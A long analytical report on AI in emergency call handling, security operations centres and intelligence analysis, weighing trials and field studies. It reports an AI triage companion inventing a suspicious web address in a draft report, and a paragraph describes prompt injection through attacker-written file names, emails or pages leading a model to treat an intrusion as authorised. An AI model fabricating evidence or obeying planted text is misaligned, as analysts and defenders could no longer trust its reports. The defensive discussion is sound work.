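One possible explanation is the way the advice arrived. In Copenhagen, alarms appeared in the middle of a call without being requested. They were usually false, and acting on one meant sending emergency vehicles. In Sweden, dispatchers asked for the comparison when they were about to choose which patient would get the ambulance. Following the marker therefore used no extra vehicle, although another patient had to wait longer. People will probably use advice more when they have asked for it and can follow it without using many extra resources.

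But the trials differ in other ways. The Danish dispatchers were looking for one life-threatening condition, cardiac arrest. They had training in how to respond to it and already recognised nine in ten of the arrests in the trial. The Swedish dispatchers were comparing people with all kinds of complaints, none of them an obvious emergency, and did only slightly better than chance. They could also consult the nurses after the calls, while the Danish dispatchers had to decide during the call.

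The effects in the two trials may not differ. Always following the AI's advice would have improved the main result by nearly the same amount in both, 9.5 points in Copenhagen and 9.7 in Sweden. Showing the advice improved it by 2.6 points in Copenhagen and 5.8 in Sweden, but each trial's range of plausible effects includes the other's result. It is therefore too early to conclude that rankings work and alarms don't. A call centre could test this by using one program that shows its advice as an alarm in some randomly chosen cases and only on request in others.

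### Models that have met only past calls

Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched for peer-reviewed studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found 18. Only the Copenhagen and Swedish trials were randomised. The reviewers rated the Swedish trial as having a high risk of bias and had "some concerns" about bias in the Copenhagen trial.

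Eleven of the 18 studies developed a model and tested it only on data from the same source as the training data. None of the 11 carried out external validation on independent data, such as data from another city. They also didn't check calibration, which is how closely the scores match the actual frequency of the predicted outcome. A call centre would have to check this before using the scores to set a threshold.

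A more accurate model is not necessarily safer. According to Lee and colleagues, a model by Wang and colleagues was 60.8% accurate, compared with 47.6% for call centre specialists. It overestimated urgency for fewer patients (31.1% compared with 45.7%) but underestimated it for more (8.1% compared with 6.7%). For every additional patient whose urgency it underestimated, it avoided overestimating about ten others. If an underestimate does more than about ten times as much harm as an overestimate, the specialists caused less harm overall despite being less accurate.

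Two of the studies looked back at how cardiac arrest programs had performed on real calls. Byrsell and colleagues found that software recognised arrests after a median of 72 seconds and dispatchers after 94, much as in Copenhagen. A 2023 study led by Blomberg found that the arrests the program missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, a report that the patient was breathing normally, or a language barrier. These probably mislead dispatchers too, in which case dispatchers and the program will tend to miss the same patients.

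In their review, Lee and colleagues found no trial of a large language model on live calls. They excluded conference papers and preprints, where a lot of computer science appears first, so they may have missed some recent work. Shekhar and colleagues gave GPT-4o Mini, now an old model, written scenarios in which it had to choose the most urgent request for an ambulance. It agreed with paramedics in 76.5% of the scenarios, and in 93.8% of those where the paramedics were unanimous. Newer models may well do better, but written scenarios can't show how any model would perform with a frightened caller on a bad line.

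A Norwegian study shows that promising results on past calls can be hard to interpret. In *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026) built a model for the emergency medical centre in Bergen. One part classifies the call transcript. Another uses the patient's hospital records and prescriptions, which the centre's staff cannot readily see during a call. The model combines the two into a probability of stroke.

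In a test on 2,980 past calls, the model had a sensitivity of 80.6% and a specificity of 79.6%, and 54.1% of its alerts were correct. But 23% of the test calls concerned strokes, because the researchers had deliberately included many. Bergen has about 650 stroke patients and 56,000 medical emergency calls a year, so the share in practice is closer to 1%. At the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would then flag about 81 of the 100 strokes in 10,000 calls, along with about 2,020 other calls. Fewer than 4% of its alerts would be correct, and the centre would get about 31 false alerts a day. Iversen and colleagues used a threshold of 50% and did not try to find a better one.

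The researchers also looked at 14 strokes that the centre's staff had missed. The model flagged six from the call alone, and nine when it also used the medical records. A system that supplies information the operator lacks may therefore be more useful than one that analyses only what the operator has already heard. However, 14 cases are far too few to give a reliable rate, and one researcher selected all of them. The model was less helpful with false alarms, correctly ruling out stroke in nine of the 41 patients whom staff had wrongly suspected of having one.

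Iversen and colleagues did not compare the model's overall accuracy with that of the staff, partly because staff accuracy is hard to measure. In separate work, they estimated that operators suspected 63.4% of strokes, counting only the code the operator had entered, or 76.8% using a revised method based on more than the codes. A model with a sensitivity of 80.6% looks like a big improvement on the first estimate but only a slight one on the second.

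### Seattle's nurse line

Seattle uses AI to identify callers who may not need an ambulance right away. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), a Seattle Times investigation, reports that the city's fire department began using live prompts in December 2023. Software from Corti, a Danish company, analyses every 911 medical call. When it rates a call as suitable for a nurse line, it sends the dispatcher a message suggesting a transfer. The nurses work at a call centre in Texas, and the city's ambulance contractor manages the line.

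A false alert in Copenhagen could waste an ambulance, but a mistaken prompt in Seattle can delay care for someone who needs it, if the dispatcher follows it. The city's usual standards for ambulance arrival don't apply to callers on the nurse line, so some may wait hours, and the city does not track how long. In 2022, a woman waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance after being transferred to the line. She never received care, and her estate is suing over her death. The AI was not involved, because the prompts had not yet begun, but the case shows how serious the consequences of transferring a call can be.

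In a 2024 Corti news release, Michael Sayre, the fire department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, credited the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department later told Beekman that the correct figure was 32%. Neither figure measures whether callers are better off. The prompts freed ambulances for other people if the additional callers needed only advice, but put any who were seriously ill at risk. There was no comparison group, so other changes may also have contributed to the increase.

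The department had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent, because some transferred callers much more readily than others. Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that this had not happened. He still described the system as validated and wanted to extend it to more urgent calls. Outsiders cannot check the claim of validation, because the department had no figures to share on whether the AI improves outcomes for callers. The most useful figure would be the share of transferred callers who later needed an ambulance or a hospital bed, before and after the prompts began.

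Chris Lombard, an assistant chief, replied that the dispatcher has the final say on each call and faces no penalty for ignoring a prompt. The department describes its use of AI in live calls as conservative. A Corti spokesperson said that the software supports rather than replaces the judgement of trained dispatchers, who make every decision under the department's protocols. The spokesperson added that the increase in transfers was in line with those protocols.

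These replies explain who is responsible, but they don't show that the prompts are accurate or that dispatchers catch the bad ones. People often follow a machine's wrong advice even when they are free to reject it. A Seattle dispatcher who wrongly transfers a caller may also never learn what happened next, so she has little chance to find out which prompts to distrust.

The city council took up the matter in September 2026. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) quotes councilmember Rob Saka's demand that people remain in the loop from end to end. They already are in the ordinary sense, because a dispatcher decides on every transfer. FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026) reports that officials were considering tracking how long callers wait for ambulances. This is a better idea because it would reveal delays, though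 not whether the prompts caused them.

A city technology officer warned the fire department about this kind of AI in a 2019 memo, which became public in November. According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), the memo warned of bias based on accent, disability and race, and the department did not address the warning before it began using the prompts. Experts have called on the city to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a summary written partly with AI tools, reports that UW Medicine, the University of Washington's health system, is evaluating the prompts but has not yet shared results. An evaluation could test for bias by comparing how often the software wrongly suggests a transfer for callers with different accents, since a citywide average could hide a serious problem for a small group.

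### Narrower uses

Other centres use AI to reduce the number of calls that staff must answer. This can help with urgent cases indirectly, because operators who spend less time on non-urgent calls, such as questions about parking, can answer emergency calls sooner.

New Orleans uses AI to handle duplicate reports of car crashes. *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026) describes a system that answers a 911 call only if all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported. It asks whether the caller is reporting that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human operator. A caller who answers "yes" hears that the city knows about the crash, and that anyone who was involved or has more information should stay on the line. Other callers may hang up.

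In this design, the caller checks the machine's guess, and the system passes anything unclear to a person. It can still fail if there is a second crash nearby and the caller wrongly assumes that the guess refers to the crash they are reporting. But the system can be useful without being perfect, because the caller would otherwise be waiting in a queue. The city's emergency communications district calls it a success but has offered little evidence beyond its own experience. The system had been running for two years before a newspaper story in July 2026 drew wide attention to it. *911 gets an AI assist* (Poltorak, 2026) reports that the district called that story "highly inaccurate" and stressed how few calls the system handles.

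The San Diego County Sheriff's Office has given AI a broader job, but only on its non-emergency line, which receives 1,200 to 1,800 calls a day. Police1, a trade news site, reports that a system called Hyper has answered calls there since March 2026. It gives information, redirects some callers to other agencies, and transfers callers to an operator if they ask, if it detects an emergency or if it cannot determine how to help. It handles up to 20% of the calls. At 20%, it would save operators 8 to 12 hours of work a day, assuming two minutes per call. The same operators answer 911 calls, so emergency callers could benefit too.

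Staff tested the system for six months before launch, using tens of thousands of recorded calls and trying to confuse it. They then let it answer real calls while someone watched, first for five minutes at a time, later for ten and eventually for several hours. Explaining the system to staff went less well, and some dispatchers thought they needed the AI's permission to send a deputy.

Captain Nathan Rowley, who runs the communications centre, told Police1 that waiting times on the non-emergency line had halved and that operators were answering 911 calls faster. The office is still collecting data, so these are early impressions. It is also training a ten-person team to answer non-emergency calls from home, which will make it harder to tell how much of any later improvement is due to AI.

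Other centres report a similar reduction in workload. In Norfolk, Virginia, AI handles more than 40% of non-emergency calls, according to WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*. The centre's manager thinks this could eventually speed up emergency responses but gave no data showing that it has. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* reports that a system in Lake County answered more than 35,000 such calls in six months, while a member of staff checked its work.

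The main danger on these lines is that somebody calls the wrong number about a real emergency and the software fails to notice. Rowley did not report how often this happens. If it happened in one of every 1,000 calls the software handled, a system handling 300 calls a day would miss about two emergencies a week, and the average waiting time would look just as good. Reviewing a random sample of the calls the software did not transfer would give an estimate of the rate.

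Many people in the profession seem to prefer this kind of limited use. Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 740 emergency communications professionals surveyed in December 2026 said AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers. Carey also reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. This figure includes centres that are only considering AI, so the share using it on live calls could be much smaller.

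## Does AI lighten the load in cyber security operations centres?

AI can take over much of the searching and writing that first-line analysts do, and analysts who use it heavily believe it saves them a lot of time. There is much less evidence on whether their decisions get better or worse. In a field study at a Florida university, analysts kept the AI's text more often than its verdict, and nobody checked independently whose verdict was right.

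### From alert to closed ticket

First-line analysts at the Florida centre receive alerts as tickets, in which they must eventually explain their decisions. Suppose a ticket is about a campus computer that has contacted a suspicious outside address. The analyst looks up that address in services that track malicious sites, then searches the central logs for the internal address that contacted it. A third system shows which device had that internal address at the time, and a fourth shows who owns the device. The analyst then writes a report and either closes or escalates the ticket.

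*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, an earlier workshop paper by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou of the Florida team, describes analysts who handle large numbers of similar alerts while moving by hand between unconnected tools. It reports that they spend much of a shift copying values from one browser tab, pasting them into the next and waiting, and only a small fraction of it deciding whether an alert is a real intrusion. Software could therefore save analysts a lot of work without making any decisions for them.

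### Two kinds of harmless alert

Analysts complained about false alarms long before language models arrived. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, studied how analysts see the alerts their tools produce. The study was qualitative, so the 99% in its title is not a measured rate. But measurements at the Illinois supercomputing centre showed that only about 0.01% of alerts there came from true attacks.

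In many harmless alerts, the software correctly reports an activity that turns out to have an innocent explanation, as it did for 49% of the Illinois alerts. These differ from false alarms, in which the software reports something that did not happen or misreads what did.

One Florida alert concerned Cloudflare tunnels, which let people reach a computer inside a network from outside. Some attackers use them to control machines they have broken into, but setting up a tunnel is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices. A more accurate detector would not remove these alerts, because the tunnel is real, and the analyst would still need to know whose it is.

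The two kinds need different remedies. A centre can fix a rule that misreads traffic. If it switches off the tunnel rule, however, it will also miss an attacker's tunnel, so it could instead record which devices may reasonably run a tunnel. An analyst could then quickly close an alert about a student's laptop and spend more time on one about the payroll server.

Both kinds contribute to alert fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts who face a steady stream of poor alerts start to suppress whole categories of them, or skim the queue by severity. These habits clear the queue but leave blind spots that a skilled attacker can use. The survey also cites Alahmadi and colleagues, who report that analysts think their decisions get worse when there are many false alarms. That impression is plausible, but it isn't a measure of how much or how quickly accuracy falls.

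### The Florida companion

Two doctoral students worked regular shifts as first-line analysts at the Florida centre for about 14 months, while their team built an AI agent (a language model that can use other software) to help with triage. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes how other analysts used this "companion" during the final four months.

The analyst gives the companion a ticket number, and the companion runs the searches that the analyst would otherwise run, choosing each one based on the last result. It then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. Its tools are read-only, so it can search the logs but can't lock an account or close a ticket. The model runs on a machine inside the centre, so the names of people and devices stay there. For most of the study the model was GLM-4.7-Flash, which is fairly small, and a stronger one might do better.

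Analysts could choose whether to use the companion. The researchers offered it only to those whom the centre's managers considered more experienced, because experienced analysts were more likely to notice its mistakes. All of them had worked there for at least six months. The researchers analysed 108 tickets dated from 29 April to 31 July 2026. Six analysts worked on these tickets, but three of them handled 100.

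The analysts hardly used the companion at first, running only three tickets through it in more than four weeks. This was partly because it described its search results in text, while analysts always attached screenshots of their searches to their own reports. One analyst insisted on repeating the companion's searches by hand. On 28 May, the researchers made the companion attach a screenshot of the page behind each search. Its use rose from 1.4% of the centre's tickets in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four weeks that the researchers tracked.

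The screenshots probably helped a lot. A language model can invent a sentence about a search result, but this model could not produce images, so a screenshot had to come from the real page. But analysts also had time to get used to the companion, and the researchers improved the layout of its reports in July. For these reasons, and because there were only three tickets before the change, the whole increase can't be attributed to the screenshots.

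Even a genuine screenshot of a search also doesn't show that the search was relevant. In one case, the alert mentioned known malware as background, and the companion looked it up and then reported it as though it were on the computer in question.

### Did the analysts catch its mistakes?

Analysts reused the draft text in 98 of the 108 tickets (91%), including 35 where they kept it essentially word for word. They agreed with the verdict in only 72 tickets (67%) and kept the recommended action in 74 (69%). Often they accepted the evidence and then made up their own minds. The study's counts give this breakdown:

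| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst closed as harmless | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them towards harmless. Fifteen of those 34 concerned the Cloudflare tunnels. The analysts knew that tunnels were common on campus, but the companion had no tool that could provide this information. Changes like these probably saved a lot of needless follow-up. They could also have dismissed a real attack, because an intruder's tunnel would look much like a student's, and the study did not follow up the closed tickets to check.

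The researchers examined the seven tickets where a "malicious" verdict became "harmless" and found only one clear error by the companion, the misplaced malware report. The other six were judgement calls, most about how much an address's clean reputation should count when its traffic matched an attack pattern.

The first row of the table may be the most important, because a wrong "harmless" verdict lets an intruder continue undetected. Analysts accepted all 38 of the "harmless" verdicts. All 38 may have been right, but the analysts saw the companion's draft before they decided, and people often follow a machine's wrong advice in that situation. Unless they ran more searches, they also had only the evidence the companion had selected.

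The researchers acknowledge that their analysts were not independent judges of accuracy, and suggest having other people redo some tickets. Even if the new reviewers found no attack among the 38 tickets judged "harmless", the true share of wrong "harmless" verdicts could still be as high as about 8%.

Reuse can also be high because a report looks right. Analysts could rewrite the companion's instructions to get their preferred steps and layout. The researchers scored how similar each draft was to the final report, on a scale where a report written from scratch gets about 50% because it covers the same incident. The median was 98.2% when analysts had written the instructions themselves and 69.8% with the original instructions. Different analysts and different weeks may explain part of the gap, but an analyst who gets a report in her own format has less reason to edit it, whether or not it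 is correct.

On one ticket, the companion invented a suspicious web address that fitted the pattern in the alert. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real search result, and the analyst found this out only by asking where the address had come from. The researchers checked the records of all 108 tickets and found no other invented evidence, so this seems to be rare. But analysts asked few questions, and in 91 of the tickets they sent the companion no further message after starting the investigation.

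### How much time did it save?

The researchers estimate that the companion saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. They measured how long each ticket took with the companion, but relied on the analysts' own estimates for manual work, which came from interviews before the analysts started using it.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the companion | Own estimate by hand | Implied saving |
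|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes | 1% to 51% |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes for a usual ticket | 49% |
| A5, if tickets were routine | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes | None (took 2.6 times as long) |
| A5, if tickets were complex | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 20 to 30 minutes | Between 3% longer and 31% shorter |

So 30% to 50% is close to the most these figures support. Later interviews produced similar figures but add little to the first estimates, because they record the same three analysts' impressions of a tool they had chosen to use. A2 thought the companion halved the time, A3 put the saving at about 40%, and A5 put it at 10 minutes a ticket.

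The true saving could be larger than the table suggests, because the recorded times include interruptions from other alerts and the ends of shifts. It could also be smaller, because analysts chose which tickets to give the companion and may have picked easy ones that they would have finished quickly by hand too. Recording the start of every ticket and randomly assigning some to the companion would settle the question, but the researchers considered a controlled experiment impractical in a working centre.

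If the companion saved 10 minutes on each of the 108 tickets, it would have saved six people a total of 18 hours over three months. A centre that used such a tool for half of a much longer queue would save far more time. A2 also said that the companion freed time to investigate tickets in more depth. Deeper investigation might be worth more than closing tickets faster, but nobody measured it.

Near the end of the study, A2 told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This suggests that the tool is useful, and also that the centre may have trouble when it fails. The centre trains students, who typically stay for one or two years. Current users learned to run the searches by hand, so they can notice when one is missing. Analysts who start with the Companion's finished drafts may never learn this, and they will soon be the experienced staff who are supposed to catch its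 mistakes.

### What analysts ask of language models

Other studies suggest that analysts use language models mainly to understand evidence and to write. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 during live work between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, which monitors other organisations' networks. About 31% of the queries concerned computer commands, and in these the analysts typically asked what a command they had found during an investigation does. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, and 11% concerned scripts and other code.

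Most conversations were brief, and three-quarters of those with more than one query had only two or three. Use grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in summer 2023 to more than 30 in early 2024. One person sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts used the model relatively little.

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model as an aid and made the important decisions themselves. The company's setup may partly explain this. The model could not search the internet or the company's security systems, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data. It would often have lacked the facts needed to judge an alert, so analysts had little reason to ask it to. The study shows what analysts found worth asking, but it does not show whether the answers helped, because the researchers did not score them or measure time saved.

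Analysts might also want to keep control of writing incident summaries. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, studied summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* reports that fully automatic summaries in this study often left out critical details or introduced factual errors. Writing the summaries with the model could reduce analysts' effort and make the summaries more readable and consistent.

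Omissions in a summary are harder to catch than errors. A reader can check a wrong date against the logs, but if the summary leaves out a second account the intruder used, nothing in the text would prompt anyone to look for it. The team might then lock the first account and consider the incident over.

Security staff seem to draw a similar line between routine writing and judgement. In interviews with 25 practitioners, *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* found that most valued language models for repetitive work such as reporting and summarising information about threats, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Yet vendors increasingly market autonomous AI for security centres while little is known about how practitioners use it, according to Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), who analysed 892 posts from three security forums on Reddit.

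The survey by Ndichu and colleagues sorts research on alert screening into four stages, which leave analysts with quite different jobs:

| Stage | What the software does | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes alerts that are probably harmless before they reach the queue | Normally never sees them |
| Prioritisation | Ranks the remaining alerts and sends them to the right people | Decides on each alert |
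| Correlation | Joins related alerts into a possible account of an attack | Tests whether the account is right |
| Generative help | Summarises, answers questions and drafts reports or response plans | Asks, checks and edits |

Filtering is the most fully automated of these. Ranking and correlation support the analyst's judgement, and conversation with a language model comes closest to shared work. But few of the 87 main studies in the survey tested their systems in working centres, and the evidence on correlation comes overwhelmingly from public test data and simulations.

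An assistant can also point analysts to evidence without suggesting a verdict. The one in *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) suggests which information to examine for each alert and shows evidence for and against each possible type of attack. In a study with 13 people who were not security analysts, it raised accuracy by 21.1% and cut the time per alert by 24%. Experienced analysts may already know where to look, so the benefit could be smaller in a real centre. The researchers trained the assistant on simulated analysts because they lacked records of real ones.

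### Showing analysts a probability

Even an accurate machine score can mislead an analyst. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an alert with a 15% chance of being real is worth investigating. But an analyst who sees "15% malicious" might reasonably read it as "probably fine" and close the alert.

Chowdhury and Tanvir propose showing a calibrated probability, a label for uncertain cases, and a recommendation that accounts for the consequences of mistakes. They compared this display with two others, using two classifiers and simulated analysts with a fixed threshold for each display.

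| Display | Escalates at | Missed attacks, logistic regression | False alarms, logistic regression | Missed attacks, random forest | False alarms, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Uncalibrated score | 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated probability with recommendation | 9.1% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

The proposed display appears to perform far better, but the simulation also changed the threshold, so it cannot isolate the effect of calibration. The label for uncertain cases had no effect. It was meant to catch alerts just below the threshold, but it applied to probabilities between 45% and 55%, and the simulated analysts already escalated everything above 9.1%.

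The evidence that an uncalibrated score does harm is also weak. Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed that analysts who saw such a score would escalate only if it reached 70%. With the random forest, this barely changed the number of missed attacks, and the total cost was slightly lower than with the verdict alone.

No real analysts took part, and a planned study with 40 people has not happened yet. Evidence from other fields gives some reason for doubt. Displaying an AI's confidence made no significant difference in the pooled experiments, and the Swedish dispatchers followed red and orange markers about equally often. A recommendation to investigate might work better than a bare number because the analyst would not have to work out what 15% implies. But it could also encourage people to follow bad advice.

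### Closing alerts without a person

The best argument for letting AI close alerts automatically is that, without it, alerts often get less than a careful human review. Some go unread, and analysts who suppress whole categories of alerts are already closing them automatically, by a cruder method. Even careful reviewers make mistakes, so a system could make some too and still be an improvement.

There is little direct evidence that such systems meet even this standard. The Florida companion could not close tickets. If it had automatically closed the 38 it rated harmless, it would have removed 35% of the tickets in the study without contradicting any analyst's final verdict. But the analysts had chosen those tickets and read the companion's drafts, so this result is enough to justify a trial but not to trust the system. A sensible trial would start with one repetitive type of alert on low-risk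 machines, such as tunnels from student laptops.

Wrongly closed alerts are also unusually hard to discover because nobody complains about them, whereas the owner of a wrongly locked account soon does. Somebody therefore has to re-examine a sample of closed alerts. That person should not have trained the system or made the decisions it learned from, and should judge each case before seeing why the software closed it. In a centre like Florida's, one of the full-time analysts could do this.

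However, random samples often miss rare attacks. If software closes 1,000 alerts a day without analysing them, and one in 10,000 is a true attack, it will miss about three attacks a month. A reviewer who checks 20 closed alerts a day, at 15 minutes each, will spend 150 hours a month, close to a full-time job. The reviewer would still have a 94% chance of finding no attacks that month, so the software would usually pass the check even though it analyses nothing.

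A centre can learn more by staging harmless imitations of attacks and counting how many of the resulting alerts the software closes. These tests cover only attacks that somebody has thought of, so random samples of closed alerts are still useful for finding unexpected problems. For example, a reviewer might notice that a rule meant for student laptops has started closing alerts about servers.

Language models add another risk, because an attacker may have written some of the text a model reads during an investigation, such as file names, emails and web pages. The model receives both this material and its instructions as text, and doesn't always keep the two apart. An attacker could plant wording that leads the model to treat an intrusion as authorised work or leave out an important fact. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing how well generative tools resist such manipulation and auditing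 the tools' permissions.

Read-only tools limit the damage because a misled model can't change other systems. The Florida researchers argue that a failed run therefore only wastes an investigation. This is true if the analyst notices the failure, but a false "harmless" verdict can let the attacker stay if the analyst believes it or if the software can close alerts on its own. In a safer design, the model could recommend closing an alert, but the alert would close only if a separate check confirmed the reason using records that the attacker could not have written, such as the centre's list of approved devices.

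## What do intelligence agencies give to AI, and what do analysts keep?

Intelligence agencies use AI to transcribe and translate speech, mark objects in images and sort documents. The CIA is preparing to let it draft parts of assessments, though the agency's leaders say people will still make the important decisions. But an analyst who makes the final decision may have seen only the evidence that software selected. Almost no public evidence shows whether these systems make intelligence judgements more accurate.

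### From collection to assessment

Suppose a government wants to know whether a neighbouring country is preparing to move missiles to the border. Its agencies collect telephone calls, satellite images, public posts and reports from human sources, and turn them into a form an analyst can read. The analyst searches this material, weighs it and drafts an assessment that opens with a few main conclusions, called key judgements. Colleagues and other agencies review the draft before it goes to policymakers.

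| Stage | What AI does | What the analyst still does | Who has described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Transcribes, translates and identifies speakers | Works out what the speakers meant | A CIA official (translation), commentators (speaker identification) |
| Images | Marks objects such as tanks and aircraft | Confirms what each object is | Outside researchers, a contractor |
| Search | Sorts documents by likely relevance | Chooses the questions and reads the documents | A think-tank paper |
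| Summaries | Condenses public material and answers questions about it | Checks the summary against its sources | Commentators |
| Drafts | Helps to write key judgements (mostly planned) | Decides what to conclude, and how confidently | A CIA official |

The best public source on the CIA's plans is an April 2026 speech by its deputy director, Michael Ellis. He said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico's coverage, lists data processing and translation among their uses. Ewbank (2024), in an Aspen Institute paper, also describes the CIA using AI for transcription and for sorting content.

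Commentators make stronger claims than officials about how much work agencies give to AI. A commentary in The Cipher Brief describes OSIRIS, a CIA platform in which language models summarise public material and a chatbot answers analysts' questions about it. The commentary claims that some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. It gives no examples or numbers, so we can't tell whether these products are routine image captions or warnings of an attack.

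Contractors make the boldest claims. DefenseScoop's *Too much data, too few analysts*, an article sponsored by the contractor GDIT, says that AI has cut the time needed to sift data from months to hours or even minutes. It offers no measurements to support this, and a faster search could still miss the most important document.

Even tasks that sound clerical, such as translation, can affect the conclusion. If a translation program turns an ambiguous word into "operation" when the speaker meant "exercise", every later reader sees a more threatening message. An analyst who doesn't know the language has no easy way to notice, so someone who knows it should check the few passages an assessment depends on.

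### Maven

Maven, the US military's system for analysing imagery and other sensor data, is unusually well documented. It grew out of a team the Pentagon set up in 2017 to bring AI into military operations. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed one version, the Maven Smart System, through a series of exercises. Her team interviewed soldiers, defence officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise.

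The system uses data from commercial and military satellites and other sensors. Object-recognition software highlights images that may show a target, and intelligence analysts review them. The system then sends the request to the officers who choose targets and through the chain of command for approval. After a strike, analysts use the system again to examine the damage.

People are in the loop at several points, but analysts start their review with the images the software highlighted. If the software misses a camouflaged missile launcher, analysts may never see it unless somebody also searches the other images.

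Some soldiers noticed drift in the software, which had become less accurate when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. They probably noticed only because they could see the images themselves, since a list of detected vehicles would have given them little sign that anything was wrong.

Probasco also reports that the corps's targeting cell, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets during Operation Iraqi Freedom. The comparison is about efficiency and does not measure how many targets the system identified correctly, how many it missed or how often people caught its mistakes.

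The comparison also cannot isolate what AI contributed. Satellites, communications and other software have improved since the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The corps worked in exercises, which ended with live fire at practice targets, while the earlier cell worked in a war. The figure of 20 covers only the targeting cell, not the 21 or more companies that helped to develop the system.

The claim has also changed as others have repeated it. Kahn and colleagues describe a hundredfold reduction in the time needed for accurate targeting. The ratio of about 100 to one refers to staff numbers, and a smaller team doesn't necessarily work faster, so a claim about time needs separate evidence.

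Army leaders hope that units with the system will eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. If 20 people split that work equally, with one person per decision, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough to confirm an obvious tank in a clear image, but it leaves little time to check whether the tank is a decoy.

The Pentagon has decided to make Maven a formal programme, according to CSET's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US forces used Maven extensively in the war against Iran, and that it got information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. These reports don't show how often the information was right.

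The point at which people check AI may also be changing. Insurance Journal (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's revised principles for selecting targets envision AI starting an action while people monitor it. A person takes the first step under current practice, so the change would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

### AI co-workers at the CIA

Ellis described AI assistants, or "co-workers", inside the software that CIA analysts already use. The assistants would flag trends, help draft key judgements, edit text and compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), the target is to have them in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

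He also promised that the assistant "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is easier to believe when the assistant compares a finished draft with written standards, after the analyst has reached a conclusion, than when it drafts the key judgements. Choosing between "likely" and "almost certain" is a large part of the analyst's thinking, and many people discover through writing that their evidence doesn't support what they meant to say.

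An AI draft may sway analysts, just as wrong ratings swayed the radiologists. The agency could measure this by having analysts record a conclusion and a probability before they open the draft, then counting how often they abandon a correct conclusion after reading it.

Ellis announced that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One reports only that AI generated it, while Semafor describes it as written without human involvement and The Decoder calls it fully autonomous. None of the three gives the report's subject or readers, or explains whether anybody approved it. The CIA kept a person in the loop only if an officer read the report and decided whether to send it; otherwise, it gave up that check as well as the writing.

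The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has stressed that "only people can decide which is the right way to go". But Insurance Journal also reports that the guidelines on AI tools did not directly specify how much human involvement they require. Ratcliffe also wants rapid adoption, and argues in The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency’s tech approach* that the agency can't wait for a risk-free approach. A general promise that people will decide could be met by an analyst who spends two days on an assessment or by one who spends two minutes approving it.

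According to The Cipher Brief, CIA analysts are already experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI output. They still have to settle how much confidence to place in an AI finding and how to distinguish it from an analyst's own judgement. A policymaker who reads "we assess with high confidence" needs to know whether that confidence rating came from an analyst or a machine.

### From a ranked list to a summary

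A search tool that ranks 400 reports about missiles may put an important one in 150th place, where the analyst is unlikely to reach it, but she can still find it by scrolling down or trying another search. If a language model summarizes the same 400 reports in one page, it may use only 15 of them. The summary looks complete, and the analyst cannot tell from it what the other 385 reports contained.

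Citations let the analyst check whether the model represented the 15 reports fairly, but not whether it should have used others. She could read a random sample of the unused reports, but a small sample would give limited reassurance. If she read 40 of the 385 and found nothing important, about 25 important reports could still be among the rest.

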